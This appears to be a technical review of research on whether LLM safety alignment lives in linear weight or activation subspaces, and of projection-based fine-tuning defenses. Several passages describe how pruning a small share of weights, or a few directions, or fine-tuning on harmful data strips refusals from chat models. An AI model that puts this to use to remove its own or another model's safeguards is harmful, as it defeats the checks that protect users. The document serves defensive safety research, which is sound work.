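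### Removing the weights that matter for refusals

One way to locate a behavior is to delete weights and see what fails. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight $w$ in Llama-2-7b-Chat by

$$\left| w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|,$$

a first-order estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change if they set $w$ to zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on answers to ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that ranked high on the first but not on the second. Deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from about zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 37.5% on those tests, so the damage could still amount to two-fifths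 of the model's advantage over guessing.

A second version deleted directions instead of individual weights. Let $\Pi^s$ project a layer's output onto the directions that account for most of it on refusals, and let $\Pi^u$ do the same for ordinary answers. The deleted part of the weight matrix is

$$(I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W,$$

which takes the important refusal directions and removes whatever they share with the important ordinary ones. In one case Wei and colleagues used the top 6 refusal directions and spared the top 96 ordinary ones, out of 4,096. The attack success rate rose to 71% on plain harmful requests and above 90% under two kinds of attack, while accuracy remained at 58%.

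Without the subtraction, deleting the single most important refusal direction reduced accuracy to 38%, which is no better than guessing. The directions that matter most for refusals therefore also matter for producing sensible text, and only what remains after the subtraction is specific to safety.

Freezing that remainder did not protect refusals. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. After 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen, 94% with 48% of the weights frozen and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped more after only 10 examples, when freezing 67% reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. An update that is zero on the frozen weights is exactly orthogonal to every possible change in them, so this is a direct test of sense (a). Freezing can fail because the other weights determine the inputs to the frozen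 ones. If a refusal score is $w_2 w_1 x$ and only $w_2$ is frozen, training can still bring the score to zero by changing $w_1$.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked instead for weights that help a model write harmful answers once an attacker has got past its refusals. They deleted 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. Harmful answers became much rarer under several attacks, and most general abilities survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. Deleting the next-ranked weights, or random ones of similar size, did not have this effect.

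The method doesn't find separate weights for every behavior. When Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge, they could not remove the knowledge without damaging other abilities. Harmful answers were also easier to separate in safety-trained models than in pretrained ones. In OLMo-3-7B, the separation grew gradually across checkpoints, especially once training included comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. Safety training may therefore create some of the structure that these methods detect. But a deletion experiment shows only that the model needs the deleted weights, not that they contain the whole mechanism. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

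### Restoring safety through a low-rank subspace

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) restore a model's safety after fine-tuning. They first train a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers. Subtracting the copy's weights from the aligned weights gives a safety vector $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. Adding the whole vector to a fine-tuned model can restore refusals, but can also damage other skills.

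To keep only the useful part, they run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the aligned model, standardize each layer's outputs, and take a singular value decomposition. The top directions form a matrix $U$, and the repaired weights are

$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,UU^\top\delta_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. (They also give stronger directions extra weight.)

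After LoRA training on news classification data mixed with harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. The repair raised this to 100% and lowered classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. An earlier method that adds an unprojected safety vector reached 51% refusals and 69% accuracy.

Another test bears more directly on whether the subspace is separate from general ability. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B further safety training on disguised harmful requests, then compared the resulting model with the original model plus only the projected part of the weight change.

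| Model | Resists disguised requests | BBH (hard reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Full safety training | 92% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Projected part only | 92% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from results like these that the safety subspace is isolated from general ability and stays stable during fine-tuning. They did not measure angles to reach either conclusion, or compare the subspace before and after fine-tuning, or compare it with the directions used for reasoning. Their proof that the safety vector shares the subspace splits the vector into a safety part and a part that suppresses general ability. It then assumes that the second part doesn't affect safety, which presupposes much of the separation in question.

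The experiments also lack a random subspace of the same rank as a control. Projection shrinks the added change, which would probably reduce the damage in any subspace. The subspace isn't always very small either. At one setting, two matrices in the same layer differ by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions they keep, so one must keep over 30%. A subspace that large could look stable even if the refusal direction turned within it, as Du and colleagues observed during fine-tuning.

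### Safety adapters and the model's main directions

Safety training can also impair general ability. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that LoRA avoids this by keeping the safety update orthogonal to the existing weights. Mou and colleagues trained several chat models on about 4,000 disguised harmful requests with safe answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA reduced the attack success rate on one test from 18.3% to 0.45%, and the MMLU score fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced the attack success rate slightly further, but MMLU fell to 9.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the drop. The fully fine-tuned models also often refused harmless requests.

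To compare directions, they took singular value decompositions of the safety update $\Delta W$ and the original matrix $W_0$. They kept the top eight input-side directions of each, as the columns of $V_\Delta$ and $V_0$, and computed

$$V_\Delta^\top V_0.$$

The measure of similarity is the largest entry in an 8-by-8 matrix of cosines. The reported results are for the matrices with the highest values, which were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

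The value for full fine-tuning is far above chance, while LoRA's is close to it. With 4,096 inputs, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions is typically about 0.04, and the largest across a couple of hundred such matrices is about 0.06. LoRA's safety update therefore overlapped with the model's main directions about as little as a random update would. LoRA starts from a random input-side factor, which may explain part of this, as it does for the document adapters of Pulici and colleagues. It can't explain all of it, because adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on finance and code overlapped more with the main directions and reduced general performance more.

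A low value also doesn't show that the two transformations act independently. Mou and colleagues' derivation requires the update to be orthogonal to every input direction that $W_0$ uses, and an ordinary weight matrix uses nearly all of them. An update that responds only to the ninth-strongest direction would have a similarity of zero and still change the layer's output on every input with a component along that direction. The measure doesn't account for how strongly the update acts along each direction, either. When Mou and colleagues included more directions than the adapter's rank, the similarity rose substantially, although the extra directions contributed almost nothing to the update.

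Their activation measurements are better evidence that LoRA's safety updates are selective. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning in most layers, but it shifted the activations less on harmless prompts and more on disguised harmful ones. This result is closer to sense (c), which depends on how the update acts on actual inputs.

### Building subspaces from weight differences

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion weights. They started with the difference between an aligned model and its base version,

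$$\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

The top $k$ output directions in the singular value decomposition of this difference form a matrix $U_k$, and their span is the candidate safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues also built subspaces from models they trained only on safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset.

Next they fine-tuned the aligned model for some other purpose and split the finished update $\Delta_T$ into two parts:

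$$\Delta_T = U_kU_k^\top\Delta_T + (I-U_kU_k^\top)\Delta_T.$$

Parallel projection keeps the first part, which lies in the candidate subspace. Orthogonal projection keeps the second part, which is orthogonal on the output side to the main directions of the alignment update. This is the condition that O-LoRA encourages between adapters, applied here after training, so it provides sense (a) but not (b) or (c).

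Any projection discards some of the update, so the researchers used two controls. One used $k$ directions chosen at random from the same decomposition, and the other used the top $k$ directions of a random matrix. If the candidate subspace is special, projecting onto it or away from it should have a different effect from doing the same with a random subspace that retains the same share of the update's squared length.

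To compare two updates, they took the fewest top directions that account for a chosen share of each update's squared length. With these directions as the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which have $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}.$$

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. If subspaces of 10 and 20 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space share five directions and are otherwise orthogonal, their overlap is 5/10, or 0.5. Random subspaces of those sizes would have an average overlap of 20/100, or 0.2.

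### Useful and harmful updates respond alike

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained each model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini grade harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5. These are the scores for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with the random-matrix control:

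| Share of directions kept | Accuracy, top directions | Accuracy, random | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Whole update | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.09 | 2.09 |

The top quarter of the directions produced 43% of the full gain in accuracy and 46% of the full rise in harmfulness, while a random quarter produced 21% and 19%. The top directions had more effect than random ones, by about the same factor for both kinds of training. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the top directions, since the share of its squared length that was kept grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that alignment changes the weights mainly along directions that generally have a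 strong effect on the model's behavior.

The symmetry is less clear in Llama-2-7B. With a quarter of the directions kept, harmfulness was 2.34 for the top directions and 1.91 for random ones, while accuracy was 0.24 and 0.23. On these figures, the top directions favored harm. But for both random controls, the harmfulness scores in the harmful run match those in a different, partly harmful run to two decimal places at all three settings that keep at most half the directions. The two runs' complete updates scored 3.41 and 3.08, so these matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. One set of scores may be a copying error, so we shouldn't put much weight on the apparent difference between top and random directions.

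### Removing the subspace from contaminated training

The second experiment more closely resembles a real defense. The researchers trained on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the candidate subspace from the finished update. Harmfulness and usefulness fell together as they removed more directions, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if the subspace were specific to safety. They report that removing the top directions reduced math accuracy more sharply than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

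These removal results appear only as plotted curves. The text cites a table to support them, but the table's caption refers to parallel projection, which keeps the subspace instead of removing it. The numbers match the caption. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the entry for 1% of the directions shows an accuracy of 0.50 and a harmfulness of about 1.6, near the aligned model's 0.47 and 1.55. Removing 1% would have left the scores close to the whole update's 0.60 and 2.16. Usefulness and harmfulness generally rise together as the update keeps more directions, which fits the paper's account. But the table doesn't test the claim about removal, because the effects of the kept and removed parts of an update need not be additive in a nonlinear network.

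Ponkshe and colleagues checked some other explanations. In two Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed almost constant under projection and the models refused at most about 6% of harmless prompts, so loss of general ability or blanket refusal alone does not explain the changes in harmfulness. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model did not separate safety from math either. The pattern also held in a Llama model trained for safety with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

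However, the candidate subspaces are limited tests of whether safety has its own subspace. The difference between a base model and its aligned version includes everything the model learned in becoming an assistant. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this training raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.21 to 0.47, so we expect some of the largest weight changes to help with math. Training only on safe answers avoids this problem, but the resulting models were not very safe. The safety-tuned Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the official chat version. Because this training improved safety so little, its weight changes may not show where more successful training stores safety.

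### What the overlap measurements can miss

The third experiment compared the main directions of the alignment, useful and harmful updates. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model, although one adds safety and the other removes it. With the safety-tuned models, the safety and useful updates overlapped most.

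This is evidence against a large subspace that alignment and harmful training both use, but weaker evidence against a small one. If each update had 500 main directions and the alignment and harmful updates shared six safety directions exactly, those six would add only 6/500, or 0.012, to the overlap. A difference of this size could matter, because Wei and colleagues' deletion of six directions had a large effect on refusals. The useful and harmful updates also started from the same weights and used the same short training recipe, which may explain some of their overlap.

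Harmful training may not need to reverse the alignment update. It could make a model comply by changing the inputs to the safety-related weights, as the freezing experiment suggests. We would then expect the harmful update to overlap little with the alignment update, even if alignment had its own subspace.

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations on math problems and on two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each dataset. The main subspaces again overlapped more than they would by chance. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the math problems, so the researchers found no subspace specific to harmful prompts.

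Overlapping subspaces can still contain separate groups. Suppose that all harmful prompts produce activations near $(1, 0)$ and all harmless ones near $(-1, 0)$. Both groups have the same main direction, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. In real models, Wei and colleagues found that linear classifiers reading individual attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy for over half of the heads. The overlap result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that refusal directions exist. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusals in a given model, and they reject only the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone.

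### Which findings conflict

Both studies found that the strongest safety directions also affect other behavior. Deleting the top refusal direction ruined general ability in Wei and colleagues' study, and the top alignment directions amplified both math and harmful training in Ponkshe and colleagues' study. But Wei and colleagues then subtracted the directions needed for ordinary answers, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not try. The interventions also differed, since Wei and colleagues deleted part of a model's existing weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues filtered a later update.

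The real disagreement with Wei and colleagues is over the general conclusion that safety "is not linearly separable". Their deletion used only linear projections and removed refusals without changing average accuracy. The updates that change only the weights Orgad and colleagues deleted also form a linear subspace. Both results are evidence that some linear subspaces affect safety-related behavior selectively. Neither result shows that fine-tuning outside those subspaces preserves refusals, and the freezing experiment suggests that it would not.

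*LSSF* comes closer to directly contradicting Ponkshe and colleagues, who predict that defenses based on projection are unlikely to reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness. Zhou and colleagues used a linear projection to separate an update's safety benefits from most of its damage to general performance. But the two subspaces come from different sources, one from activations during refusals and the other from differences in weights. Comparing the *LSSF* projection with random subspaces, and using it to filter contaminated updates, would show whether that difference explains the results.

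Mou and colleagues' measurements are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Mou and colleagues found low similarity only for LoRA. Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning, for which both groups found substantial overlap. Mou and colleagues also compared the input directions of a safety update with those of the original weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared the output directions of several updates. A safety adapter could therefore leave general ability intact, and a later math adapter could still damage safety.

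Yang, Zhang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of weight difference. They report that moving a model along the line from unaligned to aligned weights largely preserves safety, while perturbations orthogonal to that line quickly damage it. If so, keeping fine-tuning orthogonal to the alignment direction would be a poor defense. Ponkshe and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmful updates did more harm inside the top alignment subspace than inside a random one. Both findings can be true because the subspace has far more dimensions than the line. In a square matrix of width 1,536, keeping a quarter of the output directions allows updates in about 590,000 dimensions, almost all of them orthogonal to the alignment direction.

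### Filtering an update after training or during it

Ponkshe and colleagues filtered updates only after training had finished, which can overstate how much a constraint limits learning. Suppose a model's output is $w_1 + w_2$, both weights start at 0, and the new task requires an output of 1. Ordinary training moves both weights to 0.5. If a developer protects $w_1$ by undoing its change afterwards, the output falls to 0.5 and the model loses half of what it learned. If the developer freezes $w_1$ from the start, training moves $w_2$ to 1 and the model learns the task completely. But $w_2$ has moved twice as far as in ordinary training, which could be worse for safety if the old behavior also depends on it.

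Their results therefore leave open whether a constraint during training could separate safety from usefulness. They also don't rule out curved structures or subspaces obtained by other means. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that a training constraint of this kind led to less harm and slightly higher math accuracy than a rival method. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes a candidate for such a subspace, a persistent direction set by early training, along which later fine-tuning undoes safety.

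Constraining weight updates is not enough if the subspace comes from the activations rather than the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a subspace from the activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Projecting the same subspace out of the weight gradients had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without projection. However, removing the subspace from the activations also lowered a score for the intended narrow behavior from 0.902 to zero. That score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it is not a separate test of whether the model still learned the narrow task.

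A likely reason for the difference is that the projection stops the weights from learning new ways to write into the subspace but leaves the old ones in place. If an update $\Delta W$ writes nothing along a direction $v$, then $v^\top\Delta W = 0$. When training elsewhere changes the layer's input by $\Delta h$, however, the output along $v$ still changes by

$$v^\top W\,\Delta h.$$

Removing the subspace from the activations blocks this route as well.

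## How well safety methods based on projection work

Ponkshe and colleagues filtered updates after training, but many defenses apply their constraint during training. Some constrain the gradient. Others fix a layer's response to harmful prompts or limit how far the weights can move away from the alignment direction.

Researchers test most of these methods in a similar way. They fine-tune a chat model on about 1,000 examples. Typically, 10% are harmful requests with compliant answers, and the rest come from an ordinary task. They then measure the model's accuracy on the task and its harmful score, which is the percentage of its answers to new harmful prompts that a moderation classifier flags as unsafe. A common baseline is SafeInstr, which adds some harmful prompts paired with safe answers to the training data.

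### Removing the conflict between two gradients

In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce SafeGrad, which computes two gradients at every training step. One, $g_{\text{user}}$, comes from the user's data, and the other, $g_{\text{align}}$, comes from a batch of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps with the user's task would raise the safety loss, so SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

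$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{user}}, g_{\text{align}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}.$$

Otherwise it leaves $g_{\text{user}}$ unchanged. In both cases it then steps against $g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$, with $\rho = 1$ by default. This is a weak form of sense (b) because it protects only the average loss on the current safety batch, though the protected direction is always up to date.

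The safety loss is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the safety examples. The two models are identical at the start, so this loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The orthogonality constraint therefore doesn't restrict the first step. Once the weights have moved by $\Delta\theta$, the gradient is roughly $F\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for those examples, and the added term pulls the model back toward its original predictions.

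Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using training sets with different shares of harmful data. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% for all three methods below, but the harmful scores differed greatly.

| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
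| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

When 5% of the data was harmful, mixing in safety data worked as well as SafeGrad. SafeGrad did better only when the share of harmful data was higher, and it used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from projection, because SafeGrad also uses a different safety loss from SafeInstr and gives safety examples more weight. It computes a separate, full gradient for them at every step, whereas in SafeInstr they make up only about a tenth of the data. With 20% harmful data, replacing SafeGrad's KL safety loss with ordinary training on safe answers raised its harmful score from 4.4 to 11.7. That is still far below SafeInstr's 32.7, but either projection or the extra weight on safety examples could explain the remaining difference.

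The measured conflict between the two gradients was also small. Their cosine was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. With a cosine of −0.05 and gradients of equal length, the combined step would lose only 5% of its first-order benefit to safety without projection. Projection matters more when the user's gradient is much longer. At that cosine, the conflict would outweigh the safety term if the user's gradient were more than twenty times as long as the safety gradient.

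On entirely harmless data, the cosine was 0.02, so on average SafeGrad would project nothing out. Any protection would then come mainly from the added safety gradient. Harmless data can still weaken refusals, so a lack of conflict between the two average gradients is weak evidence that training is safe.

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, which also removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace and that a single example is enough to estimate its main direction. Perhaps this works because refusals often begin with similar words, so much the same weight changes make each of them more likely. A direction estimated this way might protect common refusals well but miss what is specific to a rare kind of request.

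Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of safety, which is weaker than proving that safety does not change. They report that the method restored nearly all of the original safety and remained effective under long fine-tuning and adaptive jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These tests are harder than SafeGrad's, which took safety examples, harmful training data and test prompts from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails.

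### Protecting general ability from safety training

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, reverses the roles and protects general ability while the model learns safety. It computes one loss gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful ones. It makes the two orthogonal to each other, scales them to length 1, and places them in the columns of a matrix $U$. Each safety step then uses

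$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - UU^\top g_{\text{safe}}.$$

This is again sense (b) with loss gradients. OGPSA recomputes $U$ every $K$ steps, where $K$ is 30 for ordinary training on safe answers and 5 for direct preference optimization.

OGPSA's main result is its average gain over the original model across ten benchmarks, four for safety and six for other abilities. After both stages of safety training, OGPSA raised this gain from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama-3.1-8B. The individual scores show that the gain is an average of percentage changes, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it.

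One such benchmark is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The original Llama answered 1.90% of them correctly, compared with 0.28% after ordinary safety training and 3.28% after OGPSA. These are a relative loss of 85% and a relative gain of 73%, and the gap between them adds 15.8 points to OGPSA's average advantage over ordinary training. That advantage was only 13.2 points in total, so OGPSA did slightly worse than ordinary training on the other nine benchmarks combined, by this measure. For Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points.

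The separate scores show a real but more mixed benefit. Llama's score for following instructions fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary safety training, but only to 57.7 with OGPSA. However, its score on WildChat, one of the safety benchmarks, was 45.8 with OGPSA and 59.4 without it. Protecting general ability seems to have made the safety training less effective.

Mixing in 10,000 general examples instead protected factual accuracy even better, at 4.05%, but reduced the WildChat score to 17.6. On Qwen, the average gain was 39.1% for OGPSA and 32.6% for GPM, but OGPSA's lead again depends on SimpleQA. Without it, GPM would have the higher average. The two methods had similar scores for general knowledge and following instructions.

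One experiment tested how often the protected subspace should be refreshed, which matters if protected directions rotate during training, as argued earlier. Preference training without projection lowered Qwen's SimpleQA accuracy from 3.33% to 1.57%. With a fixed subspace, accuracy fell to 1.50%, so the projection gave no protection. Refreshing the subspace every ten steps kept accuracy at 2.91%, and refreshing it every five steps kept it at 3.35%. The MMLU score, however, was highest with the fixed subspace.

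The protection also depended on the reference data. SimpleQA accuracy was 1.94% with only the helpfulness gradient and 3.17% with only the truthfulness gradient. Developers therefore have to know in advance which abilities they want to preserve, and collect examples of them.

### Keeping responses to harmful prompts fixed

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, constrain what an adapter can write. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and take the main directions of each layer's outputs as the columns of $U$. They then multiply the adapter's output by the fixed matrix

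$$C = I - UU^\top,$$

so that whatever the adapter adds is orthogonal to those directions. This is sense (d), applied to the vectors that the adapter and the original layer produce. The researchers compute $U$ once, before fine-tuning.

The constraint doesn't stop the adapter from responding to harmful prompts. If the original output on such a prompt is $(1, 0)$, the adapter may still add $(0, 5)$. Their inner product is zero, but the layer's output becomes $(1, 5)$, which is 79° away from the original. The derivation in *SaLoRA* has the same limitation, since it bounds the inner product between the adapter's output and the original output but not the size of the adapter's output.

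To motivate SaLoRA, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on a Llama model's activations to recognize harmful prompts with safe answers. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers were more than 10% less accurate at every layer. This is good evidence that the features moved, though a newly trained classifier might still find them. Li and colleagues report that SaLoRA preserved safety better than other adapter methods, with comparable or better performance on the new tasks.

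GuardSpace, from Zhang et al., instead constrains what an adapter can read. It collects the inputs that harmful prompts send into a layer as the columns of $X$, and computes $XX^\top$. The matrix $P$ then projects onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, which are the directions that those inputs never use. The layer's output on an input $h$ is

$$(W' + BAP)\,h,$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. Since $PX = 0$, the adapter contributes nothing on the stored inputs, whatever $A$ and $B$ learn. This is sense (c), so the layer-by-layer theorem applies and $P$ never needs refreshing for those inputs.

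The projector is also part of the layer, so the optimizer cannot undo the projection. SafeGrad lacks this protection because it passes its projected gradient to a version of Adam.

GuardSpace's second component splits the original weights into directions that respond strongly to harmful prompts and those that respond weakly, then initializes the adapter from the second group. Zhang et al. tested each component by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with 10% harmful data.

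| Method | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| SafeInstr | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| GuardSpace with an ordinary starting point | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |

Adding the projector reduced the harmful score from 52.0 to 3.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Because everything else stayed the same, this is much clearer evidence that the constraint works than SafeGrad's comparison with SafeInstr.

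Projectors built from three different collections of harmful prompts, or from a mixture of them, all gave low harmful scores on new prompts. The number of prompts mattered more than which collection they came from. The harmful score was 24.8 with 120 prompts but fell to between 4 and 6 with more than about 220. It also stayed at or below 3.6 when up to 20% of the training data was harmful. In another test, the attack success rate stayed near its original level through eight passes over the data with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven without it.

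The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. GuardSpace normally uses 520 prompts. At eight tokens each, they would supply 4,160 vectors, usually enough to span all 4,096 input dimensions of most layers in this model and make the projector zero. Since the model did learn, the implementation presumably uses fewer vectors or treats small eigenvalues as zero, which would make the guarantee approximate. The stored vectors also leave out the words of the refusals themselves, which an exact guarantee would have to cover.

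*SaLoRA* and GuardSpace both assume that activations on harmful prompts reveal what needs protecting. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) questions a related assumption, that raw activations reveal the safety features themselves. It models activations as sparse combinations of features and proves that estimating the safety subspace directly from them leaves an error that never goes to zero. In the same model, a sparse autoencoder can make the error arbitrarily small. This result is more worrying for SaLoRA, which protects a limited number of main directions. GuardSpace is designed to protect everything that harmful prompts activate, so it depends less on identifying which parts concern safety.

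### Staying close to the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, recommend nearly the opposite of an orthogonal update. They subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get an alignment direction, then penalize any movement orthogonal to it:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp \Delta W\rVert^2.$$

Here $C_\perp$ removes the part of the update along the alignment direction. AsFT penalizes updates orthogonal to the alignment update, which are the kind sense (a) would require. It computes the alignment direction once and needs no safety examples.

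The method improves on Safe LoRA, which applies a similar idea after training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes Safe LoRA as projecting an adapter's update onto the alignment subspace if the original and projected updates are not similar enough. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a gentler version that keeps the aligned part of a finished update intact and smoothly shrinks the rest.

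Yang et al. tested fine-tuning methods on news classification with 0% to 20% harmful data. The average harmful score was 21.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 16.2 for SafeInstr, 6.8 for Safe LoRA and 4.1 for AsFT. AsFT's average accuracy was 83.8%, slightly above that of ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT did less well on mathematics, where Zhang et al. measured a harmful score of 20.8 for AsFT and 2.4 for GuardSpace with 20% harmful data.

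Avoiding protected directions and penalizing movement orthogonal to the alignment direction can both help. The alignment direction is a single line in weight space, so the directions orthogonal to it include almost all the harmless ones and almost all the dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, so more than 99.9999% of such an update's squared length is orthogonal to that direction. Penalizing the orthogonal part is therefore almost the same as penalizing the whole update, and AsFT may work largely by keeping the weights close to their starting values.

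Suppose a model has three weights, all starting at zero. The weight $a$ lies along the alignment direction, $s$ lies along a sensitive direction with safety loss $50s^2$, and $t$ is harmless. The new task's loss is $\tfrac12(s+t-1)^2$, which doesn't depend on $a$.

| Training method | $s$ | $t$ | Safety loss | Output (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Projecting out $s$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
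| Penalty on movement orthogonal to $a$ ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

Both constraints reduce movement along $s$. Projection does so without reducing task performance, but only if developers know which direction is sensitive. The penalty doesn't require that knowledge, but it also restricts movement in the harmless direction. When a task needs only small weight changes, the effect of this extra restriction can be negligible.

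If this explanation is right, a plain penalty on the size of the whole update would work about as well as AsFT. Comparing the two would show whether the alignment direction contributes anything. AsFT's penalty also ignores the sign of the movement along that direction, so it does not penalize moving straight back to the unaligned weights, the one update certain to undo the alignment training.

Yang and colleagues define the projection onto the alignment direction as $d(d^\top d)^{-1}d^\top$ and apply it to weight matrices. If $d$ is a square, invertible matrix of weight differences, this expression equals the identity, so $C_\perp$ is zero and no update is penalized. The actual implementation must therefore differ from the formula as written, which makes the role of the direction harder to judge.

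They also argue that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to the alignment direction, because random directions had a cosine of 0.0085 with it. But two random directions for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. By that standard, the harmful updates were slightly less orthogonal than chance.

### Choosing better coordinates before freezing weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, revisit freezing safety-related weights. They argue that individual weights are the wrong units to freeze because safety information is spread over many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, rotates each weight matrix into coordinates based on harmful prompts and refusals, then freezes part of the rotated matrix.

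It collects a layer's inputs on the safety data and finds their main directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, which form the columns of an orthogonal matrix $U$. The rotated weights are

$$\widetilde W = WU.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $\widetilde W$ measures how strongly output $i$ responds to direction $u_j$. WSR-Tune scores each entry by the size of the safety loss's gradient, freezes the highest-scoring entries, and trains the others.

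A single output with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ shows why rotation can help. If the safety input is $(1, 1)$, both weights matter equally, so training can still change the response through $w_2$ when $w_1$ is frozen. The rotated coordinates use the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The safety input lies entirely along the first, so freezing the weights' coefficient in that direction keeps the response from changing.

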